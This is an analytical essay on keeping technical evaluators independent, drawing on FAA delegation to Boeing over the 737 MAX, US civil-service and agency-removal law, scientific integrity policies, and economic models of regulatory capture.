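Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for high-speed turns. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, but it did not update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's checkers. That office learned of the redesign after the Lion Air crash. Also in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA group that decides what training pilots need for permission to drop MCAS from the flight manual. The group agreed without knowing that the software had become more powerful. FAA test pilots did know, because the change affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell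 the other offices.

A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several of Boeing's checkers knew of this between 2015 and 2018. Another checker asked in 2016 whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did in both crashes. Boeing concluded that the design violated no requirement. None of this reached the FAA, and no rule required the checkers to report it.

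Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an earlier review supports its central account. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

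The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. Stricter compliance with the existing rules would therefore not have been enough. The rules alone don't explain the failure, however, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

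### FAA managers and their own specialists

On other matters the FAA's engineers did have the information, and their managers overruled them. The clearest example on the 737 MAX involves the cables that move the rudder. In 1989 fragments from an exploding engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, which crash-landed in Iowa, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would require reexamining how well its controls could survive such an explosion.

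When the new engines came, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without redesigning the cables. At least six specialists refused to agree. The dispute went to a review board, which convened a panel of four FAA engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the managers' method fell below the minimum level of safety, and the board supported the finding. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all rules and procedures, and closed the matter. By then at least 18 FAA officials had opposed the decision: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot.

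The dissent channel gave the engineers a hearing and an independent second opinion, but it did not require the manager to explain why they were wrong about the cables. The lack of such an explanation had also weakened the FDA's decision on Menaflex.

Boeing won a similar dispute over the 787 more quickly. It had removed copper foil that protected the wings from lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA agreed. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts feared that fuel would be more likely to ignite. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Bahrami told committee staff that a manufacturer may build whatever it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it delivers nothing unapproved. One FAA official saw building the wings before approval as a tactic, since managers find it harder to refuse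 a change when refusal means scrapping finished wings.

An overruled specialist can still be wrong, and neither the cables nor the foil has caused a known accident. The 787's lithium batteries are a better test of the specialists' judgment. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed during certification that the batteries be enclosed in steel. Managers left the choice to Boeing's checkers, who accepted the batteries without an enclosure. The FAA grounded the fleet after two battery incidents in January 2013, then required a steel container vented to the outside.

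### Pressure on the checkers

In November 2016, at the height of work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised checkers. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two former heads of the 737 MAX programme told committee staff that they knew of the results but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

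The survey measures perceptions of potential pressure and does not count changed findings, which would be stronger evidence. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of undue pressure on checkers, and the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over it in November 2018. Boeing asked for three extensions before answering, and the FAA rejected the answer.

FAA staff felt pressure too. In the agency's own survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 safety staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. Still, 69 per cent of respondents felt comfortable reporting a safety concern.

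After the 737 MAX crashes, whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, about the tests the FAA ran before letting the plane fly again. The committee's staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. FAA employees conducted that test themselves, so ending delegation would not have prevented the influence the staff described.

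### The case for delegation

Boeing has many engineers, and they know its aircraft better than anyone else. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take back all the delegated work. Many of the recruits would have to come from the manufacturers, and their knowledge of current designs would decline with each year after they left.

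Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to the companies they check. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is engaged and supervises it well. Defenders can also point out that American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, when company employees did most of the certification work.

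That record is strong evidence that delegation is compatible with safety. It is weaker evidence about Boeing's version of delegation, because many of the aircraft in service had been reviewed under the older system, in which checkers dealt directly with the FAA. The international reviewers also noticed that the FAA had let Boeing approve some of the certification plans, which did not appear to be common practice with other manufacturers.

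The weak point is the choice of what to delegate. The FAA can safely delegate routine items only if it knows which ones are routine, and it relies on the company's description to decide. Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound ordinary, and the checker who might have corrected the description was a Boeing employee. Unions representing FAA engineers had warned in February 2017 that a company with so much money at stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly. Economists had already found a similar weakness among pollution auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid. Auditors whom AI companies choose are in the same position.

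Delegation seems defensible when the agency has enough experts of its own to question the company's account and the checkers can speak freely to those experts. During the 737 MAX review, the FAA had too few experts, and the checkers were not fully free to speak to them.

### The 2020 reform act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation and tried to repair the barriers around it.

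| Barrier | What the act changed |
|---|---|
| Choice of checkers | The FAA must approve each new checker at a maker of large airliners |
| Access to the FAA | FAA advisers work with the checkers, who may contact the agency directly |
| Pressure inside the company | Interfering with a checker is illegal, and supervisors who do it face fines |
| Work the FAA keeps | The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates a critical design feature |
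| Disclosure | Manufacturers must report safety-critical information, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command |
| Appeals to FAA managers | Managers must decide in writing and disclose private contacts with the company during the appeal |
| Job moves | The two-year limit on representing a former charge now covers certification engineers, and supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them in the past year |
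| Outside review | A panel of experts examines how manufacturers run their units of checkers |

Several of these would have applied directly to the 737 MAX. Boeing would have had to disclose what MCAS did, and the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react in time before delegating the work. The appeal rule applies to certification some of the discipline that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only in formal hearings. It might have slowed the reversal over the 787's wings, since a manager would have had to write down the reasons.

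After the act, Boeing still employs the checkers, sets their salaries, and decides whom to promote or lay off. A fine for interference works only if the checker reports the interference.

### The door plug and Boeing's delegation since 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and refitted it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so inspectors didn't know to check the panel.

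This was a manufacturing failure, while most of the 2020 act concerns design. It is still a revealing test of separating evaluators from the company, because the FAA had taken back part of the work. Since late 2019, its own inspectors had issued every new 737 MAX its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual plane is fit to fly. They certified the Alaska Airlines plane too, but at the end of production, when the finished cabin wall hid the missing bolts.

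The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, mainly blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers. It also found that the FAA had not addressed repeated lapses in Boeing's records of parts removal. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's head, admitted to senators in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had focused on auditing paperwork instead of inspecting the work.

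The expert panel required by the act, which had started work well before the accident, published its report in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit of checkers had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, especially in setting salaries and ranking staff for layoffs. The panel also found that many Boeing employees did not share senior managers' view of the company's safety culture.

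The old behaviour appears to have continued despite the new prohibition. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that an employee had pressed a checker to sign off a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, although the checker had decided that the plane did not comply. The proposed fines are trivial for a company that sells each of these planes for tens of millions of dollars, though the case could also be read as a success, since the checker resisted and the FAA found out.

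Boeing keeps its delegation in the meantime, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025. In late September 2025 the agency also began to restore some of the authority it had withdrawn. Boeing and FAA inspectors now issue airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA gave the usual reason for delegation, which is that inspectors who spend less time on final certificates can spend more time watching production, the stage at which the bolts went missing.

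The alternating weeks also allow a rough comparison between planes certified by Boeing and planes certified by the FAA. If Boeing's turned out to have more defects, that would be direct evidence that delegation lets more defects through. The comparison is rough because everyone in the factory knows who is certifying planes that week.

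## Protecting evaluators' jobs, findings and dissent

Government evaluators do not work for the company they judge, as Boeing's checkers do, but their superiors may answer to a minister or president who strongly prefers a particular result. The law can make evaluators hard to dismiss, stop other officials from changing or suppressing their reports, and give them a way to record disagreement. In the United States, job protection weakened considerably in June 2026, so the rules on reports and dissent now matter more.

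### Tenure

An American agency cannot dismiss most of its career staff at will. It has to follow a set procedure and show misconduct or poor performance. This protects evaluators mainly because the agency must give a reason that somebody else can check. If the head of the battery agency wanted to dismiss the engineer who reported three fires in forty, she would need evidence of misconduct or bad work.

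The procedure can also protect people who do bad work. *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, President Trump's executive order of 3 June 2026, says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. The order gives no source for these figures, which measure supervisors' beliefs, not how often removals succeed. Still, a careless tester is dangerous in a safety agency, and supervisors who expect a removal to fail may never attempt it.

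Tenure does less to stop an agency from moving someone to an unsuitable job. In 2017 the Interior Department transferred dozens of senior managers to posts unrelated to their skills. Berman describes the case of Joel Clement, whom the department moved from climate change projects to oil accounting, in which he had no experience. He filed a whistleblower suit, arguing that the department wanted to reduce its work on climate change. The department had kept such poor records that its inspector general could not determine whether the transfer was unlawful retaliation.

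Clement belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which Congress created in 1978 to give agencies capable managers who would stay from one administration to the next. Although this reform was meant to make government more efficient, the department could use it to put Clement, a climate specialist, in charge of accounts. A rule requiring a written and dated reason before each transfer took effect would at least have given the inspector general a record to examine.

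Employees also need a working tribunal to enforce their rights. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on federal employment disputes, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. An evaluator with a strong case could have waited years for the board's decision.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Trump's June 2026 order removed the ordinary dismissal procedure for a category of senior career staff. He had created the category in October 2020 as Schedule F and revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. It covers positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) told agencies to date transfers into the category from the day of the order and process them within a week.

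The order covers about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 the personnel office first estimated. The office's director said that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. Defense One (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not easily check these figures, because the order's appendix identifies positions by the agencies' internal codes.

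*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026), the most detailed analysis of the appendix, found listed positions in 54 major agencies. The White House budget office, whose staff review other agencies' rules, had 137 listed positions and 518 employees, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 listed positions and more than 74,000 employees.

Most of the titles are managerial, but some are scientific. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention placed epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians in the schedule. Bednar warns that a listed title does not mean that everyone who holds it has lost tenure, and the appendix does not show what policy work these scientists do. The argument for making a physician removable at will is much weaker if she is a technical evaluator who counts measles cases than if she influences policy by deciding which vaccines the agency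 will recommend.

Protecting managers' jobs may matter more than protecting scientists' jobs. At the EPA and the FAA, career managers changed or overruled their own specialists' work. A laboratory chief whom the agency can dismiss at will has more reason to do the same, even if every chemist in the laboratory keeps full tenure. Bednar argues that presidents gain control over the daily work of career staff through these managerial posts.

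The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the posts remain career positions with non-partisan hiring, and that agencies will remove people without regard to political affiliation. This promise does not address an evaluator's main worry, which is being removed by a superior who dislikes a test result. The order's stated purpose is to remove people for misconduct or poor performance, but without the old procedure an evaluator has much less chance to show that the reason given for a removal is false. The January 2025 version also let agencies remove employees who failed to "faithfully implement administration policies". An appointee who had promised to approve a chemical might use that standard against a toxicologist who reports that it causes cancer, even though reporting the finding is not a refusal to implement policy.

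The order also directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for staff in the schedule. For the scientists among them, this means that the superiors who can dismiss them may also decide their bonuses.

Four organisations, including two unions of federal employees, had sued before the order, and most of these cases had been on hold until the first transfers. They argue that the statute's wording does not cover posts like these, and that the government took away employees' tenure, which they regard as a kind of property, without notice or a hearing. They also object that the personnel office ignored or misrepresented many of the more than 40,000 comments on its rule. Of all the comments, 94 per cent opposed the change. An agency must answer serious objections, although the number of comments has little bearing on whether a rule is lawful.

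Bednar thinks the administration chose a short list of mostly senior people so that it would win in court, and that it will add others later. He had warned against the policy from the start and cannot observe the administration's motives, but the earlier estimate of 50,000 supports his reading. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) also described the order as more restrained than expected.

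Political leaders can also influence who applies for a job. Under Trump, the personnel office added an essay question to more than 70,000 federal job postings, asking how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and priorities. According to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the question because it probably violated applicants' freedom of speech. He did not stop agencies from using the answers they already had. A new government may reasonably ask a future policy adviser such a question, but it has no bearing on the work of a crash investigator or a statistician, and it may deter candidates who expect to report unwelcome results.

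### Removal of agency heads

The head of an agency is rarely a technical evaluator, but decides how much outside pressure reaches the evaluators. A commissioner whom the President cannot dismiss over a disagreement is freer to refuse a demand. Between 1935 and 2026, American law let Congress protect the members of many commissions in this way.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1926, in a case about a postmaster, that presidents may remove executive officials at will. It made an exception nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held that the dismissal was unlawful because the commission assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power.

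In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the law, but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, so the President must be able to remove the people who exercise that power. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

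The ruling matters for commissions but changes nothing for an agency such as the EPA, whose administrator the President could already dismiss. The NRC writes binding rules and issues licences, so the same reasoning seems to cover its members and to weaken Christopher Hanson's claim that his dismissal was illegal. Financial Express' *SCOTUS expands Trump powers over independent govt agencies* reports that more than two dozen other agencies have similar protections, and that the Court did not clearly settle whether they will keep them. If members of one of these agencies, the Merit Systems Protection Board, lose their protection too, civil servants who contest a dismissal will bring their cases to people whom the President can also dismiss.

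Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that dozens of independent commissions were now likely to become "purely executive agencies". The ruling may also affect career staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority used exceptionally broad language about the President's power over subordinates and made no exception for civil-service protections. She added that other precedents still protect these employees.

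Part of the opinion could help evaluators. Roberts wrote that some offices have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. On this reasoning, a body that tested products and reported the results to Congress, without making rules or punishing anyone, might still have leaders whom the President could not remove, though the Court did not decide the point. Such a body could not order a recall, so its report would go to a regulator under the President's control.

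### Scientific integrity policies

Agencies can also protect the report rather than its author. By the end of the Obama administration, 24 federal agencies had adopted scientific integrity policies, which are internal rules meant to keep politics out of research. A typical policy includes a commitment to that principle, guidance for scientists on talking to the press, and procedures for settling scientific disagreements and reporting misconduct. A scientific integrity officer usually handles complaints.

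These policies did little to restrain political appointees in Trump's first term. In May 2018 news broke that the administration had suppressed a study by the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry on PFAS, chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. The study would have shown that PFAS are dangerous at much lower levels than the EPA had called safe. In 2020 an investigation found that leaders of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had violated the agency's policy in connection with Hurricane Dorian. That investigation made public what had happened, which many complaints do not.

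Berman traces the weakness to enforcement. An integrity officer has no authority to investigate a senior appointee fully. The civil-service disciplinary process does not apply to appointees, who answer only to the politician who chose them. A later president can also rescind or ignore a policy that rests on a presidential instruction. The Biden administration brought together 48 experts from 29 agencies to improve the system, then published a model policy in 2023. Under the policy, agencies should clearly state the consequences of a violation, but it did not specify what those consequences should be.

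### The case for a statute

Berman therefore argues for an act of Congress. Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman, introduced the Scientific Integrity Act in 2017 and reintroduced it in each of the next three Congresses. It would require every agency that funds or conducts research to have an integrity policy, and ban covered officials from altering findings or censoring scientists. The 2021 version would also have barred political considerations from certain personnel decisions, a rule Berman thinks might have prevented Clement's transfer.

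The bill came closest to bipartisan support in 2019, when a House committee approved it 25 to 6. Six Republicans voted for it after the Democrats dropped a section that would have given scientists more freedom to talk to the press. Frank Lucas, the Republican who proposed the change, said every administration deserved a chance "to shape policy and message". The compromise was fair up to a point, since a press office can speak for the agency without changing the report. But the scientist who wrote the report is the person best placed to notice if the press office misdescribes it.

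Bill Posey feared that the bill would empower unelected officials, but he also called it a "paper tiger" because it contained no penalties. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, agreed that it was too weak. She wanted employees to have an explicit right to report violations without reprisal.

Berman would add a definition of scientific integrity, which was missing from all three versions she examined. Under her proposal, agencies would have to consider the scientific evidence in good faith and explain in writing any decision to depart from it. Panels drawn from several agencies would investigate senior officials and publish their findings. Civil servants who broke the rules could face a warning or suspension.

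Appointees are harder to punish. The Office of Special Counsel, which brings cases against federal employees, doubts that the Constitution lets it do more than perhaps fine officials confirmed by the Senate. Berman proposes undoing what the appointee did, for instance by reversing a retaliatory transfer, and naming the official in a public database of investigations. Publicity looks like the safest part of her plan after the Slaughter ruling, because it does not limit whom the President may employ or dismiss. Its effect depends on whether voters care, since a president who wanted the finding changed may approve of what the appointee did.

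Politicians can also exploit a statute meant to restrain them. Since 1972 federal law has required advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" without defining the phrase, and politicians have used the requirement to justify nominating scientists with conflicts of interest or extreme views. Berman cites Union of Concerned Scientists figures showing that academics fell from 79 per cent of members on the EPA's advisory boards in 2017 to 50 per cent in 2018, while industry's share rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Administrations could exploit a ban on "improper" changes to a report in the same way if each decided for itself what was improper. A duty to keep and publish the evaluators' signed version is harder to reinterpret.

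### Publication and the Pentagon's test office

The timing of publication is easiest to protect when the date is set before anyone knows the result. The battery agency could announce before testing that it will publish on 1 June, and let the director see the report only on the evening of 31 May. She would have time to prepare a statement but not to negotiate over wording, and people would notice if the report did not appear. A fixed date suits routine work better than research. The rule should let the evaluators delay publication for a stated technical reason, such as an engineer discovering on 20 May that a thermometer was faulty.

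A law requiring evaluators to publish their findings still leaves the government in control of the staff and the website. In the US Defense Department, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reviews whether new weapons work and are safe. Congress gave it responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The office must send Congress an annual report and publish it online, but its staff work for the department that buys the weapons.

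In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office to save money. Army Times reported that it lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget. The proposed cuts came to $300 million, about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the department later proposed for 2027. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon was trying to field weapons faster than the office could find their faults.

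By that summer the office had also taken its annual reports off the public internet. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open them, including those that had been public for years. A department official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American military weaknesses. Small disclosures can reveal more together than separately, but an adversary could already have copied the older reports, and the department could leave sensitive details out of a public version. Outsiders now cannot check whether a weapon that failed a test two years ago has since passed.

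Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that the public reports help get dangerous faults fixed before soldiers are hurt. They asked for answers by 26 August 2026. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, found it suspicious that the department had weakened the office before asking for so much more money. He expects the planned Golden Dome missile defence system to do badly in realistic tests. The timing does not prove a motive, and the official reason for the staff cuts was cost.

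Nobody has shown that an official rewrote one of the office's findings, but the department could reduce what the public learns without rewriting any. A stronger law would set a minimum budget or staff for the office, or have Congress publish the reports itself. Publishing them would not restrict the President's choice of personnel, though Congress would still have to deal with classified material.

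### Dissent channels

Even if nobody alters a report after it leaves the laboratory, it can be wrong or omit the view of a scientist whom colleagues outvoted. American whistleblower law is a poor fit for such disputes. In an April 2023 letter that Berman cites, a group of science policy organisations pointed out that the law does not protect disagreement over policy. An engineer who thinks her agency should have tested the battery packs at 45 °C instead of 40 °C needs a way to have other engineers consider the point, but she is not accusing anyone of a crime or of wasting money.

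The value of a dissent channel depends largely on whether the decision-maker answers the objection. Ellis Unger's superior answered his objection over eteplirsen, but the FAA's manager did not answer the one over the 737's rudder cables. The channel's value also depends on people being willing to use it, and that willingness is now in doubt at the NRC.

The organisations behind the 2023 letter suggested deadlines for handling complaints about scientific integrity: ten working days to decide whether to investigate, 45 to reach a finding and 30 for an appeal, or 17 weeks in total. The battery engineer who objected in March would have an answer by July, which is fast for an official inquiry but too late for people who bought their bicycles in the spring. If the danger is immediate, an agency could attach the objection to the report straight away and investigate it afterwards.

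The investigators also need some distance from the people they investigate. Berman considers panels drawn entirely from outside the executive branch, panels of integrity officers and other executive officials, and panels that add career volunteers and staff from inspectors general. She prefers to build on an existing White House subcommittee of integrity officers and other officials because many of its procedures are already in place. This is practical, but she notes that the party in power controls the White House science office. Inspectors general are not fully secure either, since Trump fired or sidelined several in his first term. A panel of outsiders would be better placed to investigate a senior appointee, even if it took longer to set up.

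Scientists could become reluctant to raise ordinary disagreements, such as how to treat missing data, if doing so might lead to a formal misconduct investigation. Berman would leave purely scientific disputes with the agency's own integrity officer and send only those involving senior officials to the panel. Someone would have to sort the complaints, which would be hardest when an appointee has a respectable scientific argument, as Vinay Prasad did about Moderna's flu vaccine trial.

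Protection from retaliation has to cover the content of the dissent as well as the act of filing it. The 2023 letter asked for a ban on retaliation over research results or a differing professional opinion. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that defends whistleblowers, proposed penalties for anyone who violates an integrity policy. It cited the existing rule under which supervisors who retaliate against whistleblowers face a three-day suspension and possible demotion for a first offence and removal for a second. These penalties would apply to a career manager who punished the battery engineer, but not to an appointee who told the manager to do it.

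### Control by elected leaders

Every protection described here gives unelected people some power that voters cannot directly take away. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, made the strongest modern version of this democratic objection. He argued that voters can hold the government to account only if one President is responsible for the people who carry out the law, because voters then know whom to blame and remove when officials use power badly. He also argued that an agency free of the President is still subject to politics because it becomes more dependent on Congress.

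This last point is sound, but the President's power to dismiss the head of an agency does not shield its evaluators from demands by Congress. The FDA commissioner served under the President when members of Congress pressed the agency over Menaflex, and the pressure still affected the review.

The objection is stronger when the experts are mistaken. Specialists who recruit and review one another and cannot lose their jobs may keep using a bad method for years. Elected leaders need some way to correct them. They can order a second study, appoint outside reviewers, ask a different question or dismiss someone whose work other scientists have found to be poor. Each of these leaves the original finding in place, so later readers can judge whether the experts or the politicians were wrong.

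Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes an interview in which Slaughter argued that independence lets boards decide "on the merits, about the facts". But commissioners also make policy choices, and her argument does not justify denying voters any control over those. It is a stronger argument for protecting evaluators, who establish the facts, than for protecting commissioners, who decide what to do about them.

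Berman, like the Brennan Center's task force, would let appointees decide how to act on the evidence but not manipulate it, and she would also stop them from punishing the scientists. Roberts's own reasoning supports this limit. If an official changes "caught fire" to "showed thermal events" before the report comes out, voters cannot know that the official ignored a danger, so they cannot blame the official for it.

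George W. Bush and Barack Obama both refused to set a stricter limit on ozone, an air pollutant that harms the lungs. In a comparison that Berman cites, the legal scholar Kathryn Watts observes that Bush worked largely through the White House budget office and out of public view, whereas Obama issued a written statement making clear that he had personally stopped the rule. Environmentalists could object to both decisions, but only Obama had told them whom to hold responsible. A president who wants the same outcome without the criticism has good reason to prefer Bush's method, so a duty to explain needs a legal basis that the President cannot withdraw.

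## What models predict and what measured comparisons find

A firewall may be worth having just because it shows voters whom to blame, but people who use a product care more about whether the firewall makes it safer. It does so only if freeing evaluators from outside pressure improves their judgment more than having less information worsens it. Economists have studied both effects with mathematical models, experiments and large data sets. There is good evidence that evaluators report more honestly when the companies they check do not choose or pay them. There is less evidence on separating evaluators from politicians, and it is more mixed.

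### Dividing the work between two regulators

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who would take a bribe to hide what they know about a company. A government can keep such regulators honest by paying them more for an accurate report than the company would pay for their silence. The government must pay more when the possible bribe is larger, so the question is whether splitting the work between regulators reduces the possible bribe.

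In a hypothetical example, a plant has a faulty boiler and faulty wiring. Hiding both faults saves the company $8 million, but hiding only one saves $2 million, because fixing the other means closing the plant anyway. A single inspector who knows about both faults can demand nearly $8 million for her silence. If one inspector checks the boiler and another checks the wiring, and neither knows what the other has found or agreed to, each can only be sure that her silence is worth $2 million. The government then has to outbid a total of $4 million instead of $8 million.

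The result holds when regulators make what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which are demands the company would accept whatever its circumstances. It doesn't cover a regulator who risks a bigger demand that the company might refuse. Presumably it also doesn't cover two inspectors who share information, since together they know as much as the single inspector did.

Splitting regulators also has a drawback. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two and finds that under two, the company makes less extra profit from its private knowledge, but production is less efficient. In the model, governments accept this because they cannot reliably commit to a bargain with the company.

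These models support real agency splits less than they seem to. Laffont and Martimort's model divides information between regulators, whereas Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission so that the safety regulator would no longer have to promote reactors. The FDA's practice of having doctors and statisticians write separate reviews is closer to the model. Although Biogen worked closely with one FDA office for a year, the statisticians still recorded their doubts about Aduhelm. The model also leaves out any politician with power over both regulators, such as the Interior Secretary, who oversaw both offshore agencies after the 2011 split.

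### Regulators who avoid complaints

A regulator who would never take a bribe may still favour a company to avoid public criticism. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied this motive in the state commissions that set American electricity prices. A commissioner should open a price review when a utility's costs have fallen and leave prices alone otherwise. The utility knows its costs exactly, but she sees only an imperfect sign of them. The utility threatens to publicise her mistake if she opens a review when costs have not fallen, but it keeps quiet if she leaves prices alone when they have.

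Suppose that able commissioners read the sign correctly 90 per cent of the time and weaker ones 60 per cent, and that half of all commissioners are able. Each knows her own ability, but future employers do not. If every commissioner acts on what she sees, Leaver's equations give the following results:

- After a tough decision that proves right, an employer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the commissioner is able (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6).
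- After a tough decision that proves wrong, the chance falls to 20 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.4).
- After a generous decision, the employer learns nothing and stays at 50 per cent.

A weaker commissioner who is tough can expect to be right 60 per cent of the time. Her reputation is 60 per cent if she is right and 20 per cent if she is wrong, so on average it would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 44 per cent. She does better by being generous, which keeps it at 50 per cent. An able commissioner who is tough can expect 56 per cent, so she has no reputational reason to be generous.

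The weaker commissioner also gets satisfaction, W, from making a correct decision, and she puts weight δ on her reputation. When her evidence points to low costs, being tough raises her chance of being correct from 40 to 60 per cent, which is worth 0.2W to her, but lowers her payoff from reputation by 0.06δ. With these numbers, she starts giving in to the utility once δ is more than about 3.3 times W. She does not give in every time, because if weaker commissioners were never tough, employers would treat toughness as proof of ability and she would want to be tough.

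The bias arises because outsiders learn about only one kind of mistake. Leaver shows that it disappears if they learn the outcome of every decision, or of none. This supports publishing the evidence behind lenient decisions as well as strict ones, so that outsiders don't hear about the agency only through the company's complaints.

Safety regulators could also be biased in the opposite direction, toward strictness. An overly generous electricity price can go unnoticed for years, but a plane crash quickly reveals that an aircraft was certified too leniently. The news is also more likely to report the death of a patient killed by a bad drug than of one who died waiting for a good drug. Fear of criticism would therefore tend to make regulators strict about sudden, traceable harms and lenient about slow ones, such as cancers from a chemical that thousands of people have breathed.

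Leaver tested her model against the theory of capture by bribery. If long terms give companies time to corrupt commissioners, commissions with longer terms should open fewer reviews when costs are falling. If commissioners mainly worry about their next job, longer terms should free them to open more reviews. Data from state commissions fitted the second prediction. In the 2007 working version, Leaver estimated that lengthening terms from five to six years raised the yearly chance of a review by about six percentage points on average. The increase was about twelve points for utilities with the lowest operating costs and zero for those with the highest.

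She estimated that each extra year in a regulator's term saves an average household about $20 a year. That assumes the household uses 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which is closer to typical American use, the saving would be about $7. The study covers decision-makers rather than technical evaluators, and looks at prices rather than safety, but it is still a good reason not to assume that short terms protect a regulator's independence.

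Evidence on patent examiners suggests that job prospects can also bias technical staff directly. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. Longer terms would reduce this problem only for examiners who planned to stay.

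### What an evaluator can tell a superior with different aims

Information can be lost between an evaluator and an agency head even when nobody edits the report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an expert who knows a fact, advises someone who does not, and wants a different decision from the one that person would make.

Suppose a product's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the evaluator knows it. The agency head wants restrictions that match the number exactly, but the evaluator wants them 10 points stricter. If the head believed every report, the evaluator would report 60 for a product that scored 50. The head knows this and discounts the report, so the evaluator exaggerates further, and the head can no longer work out the exact score from the report.

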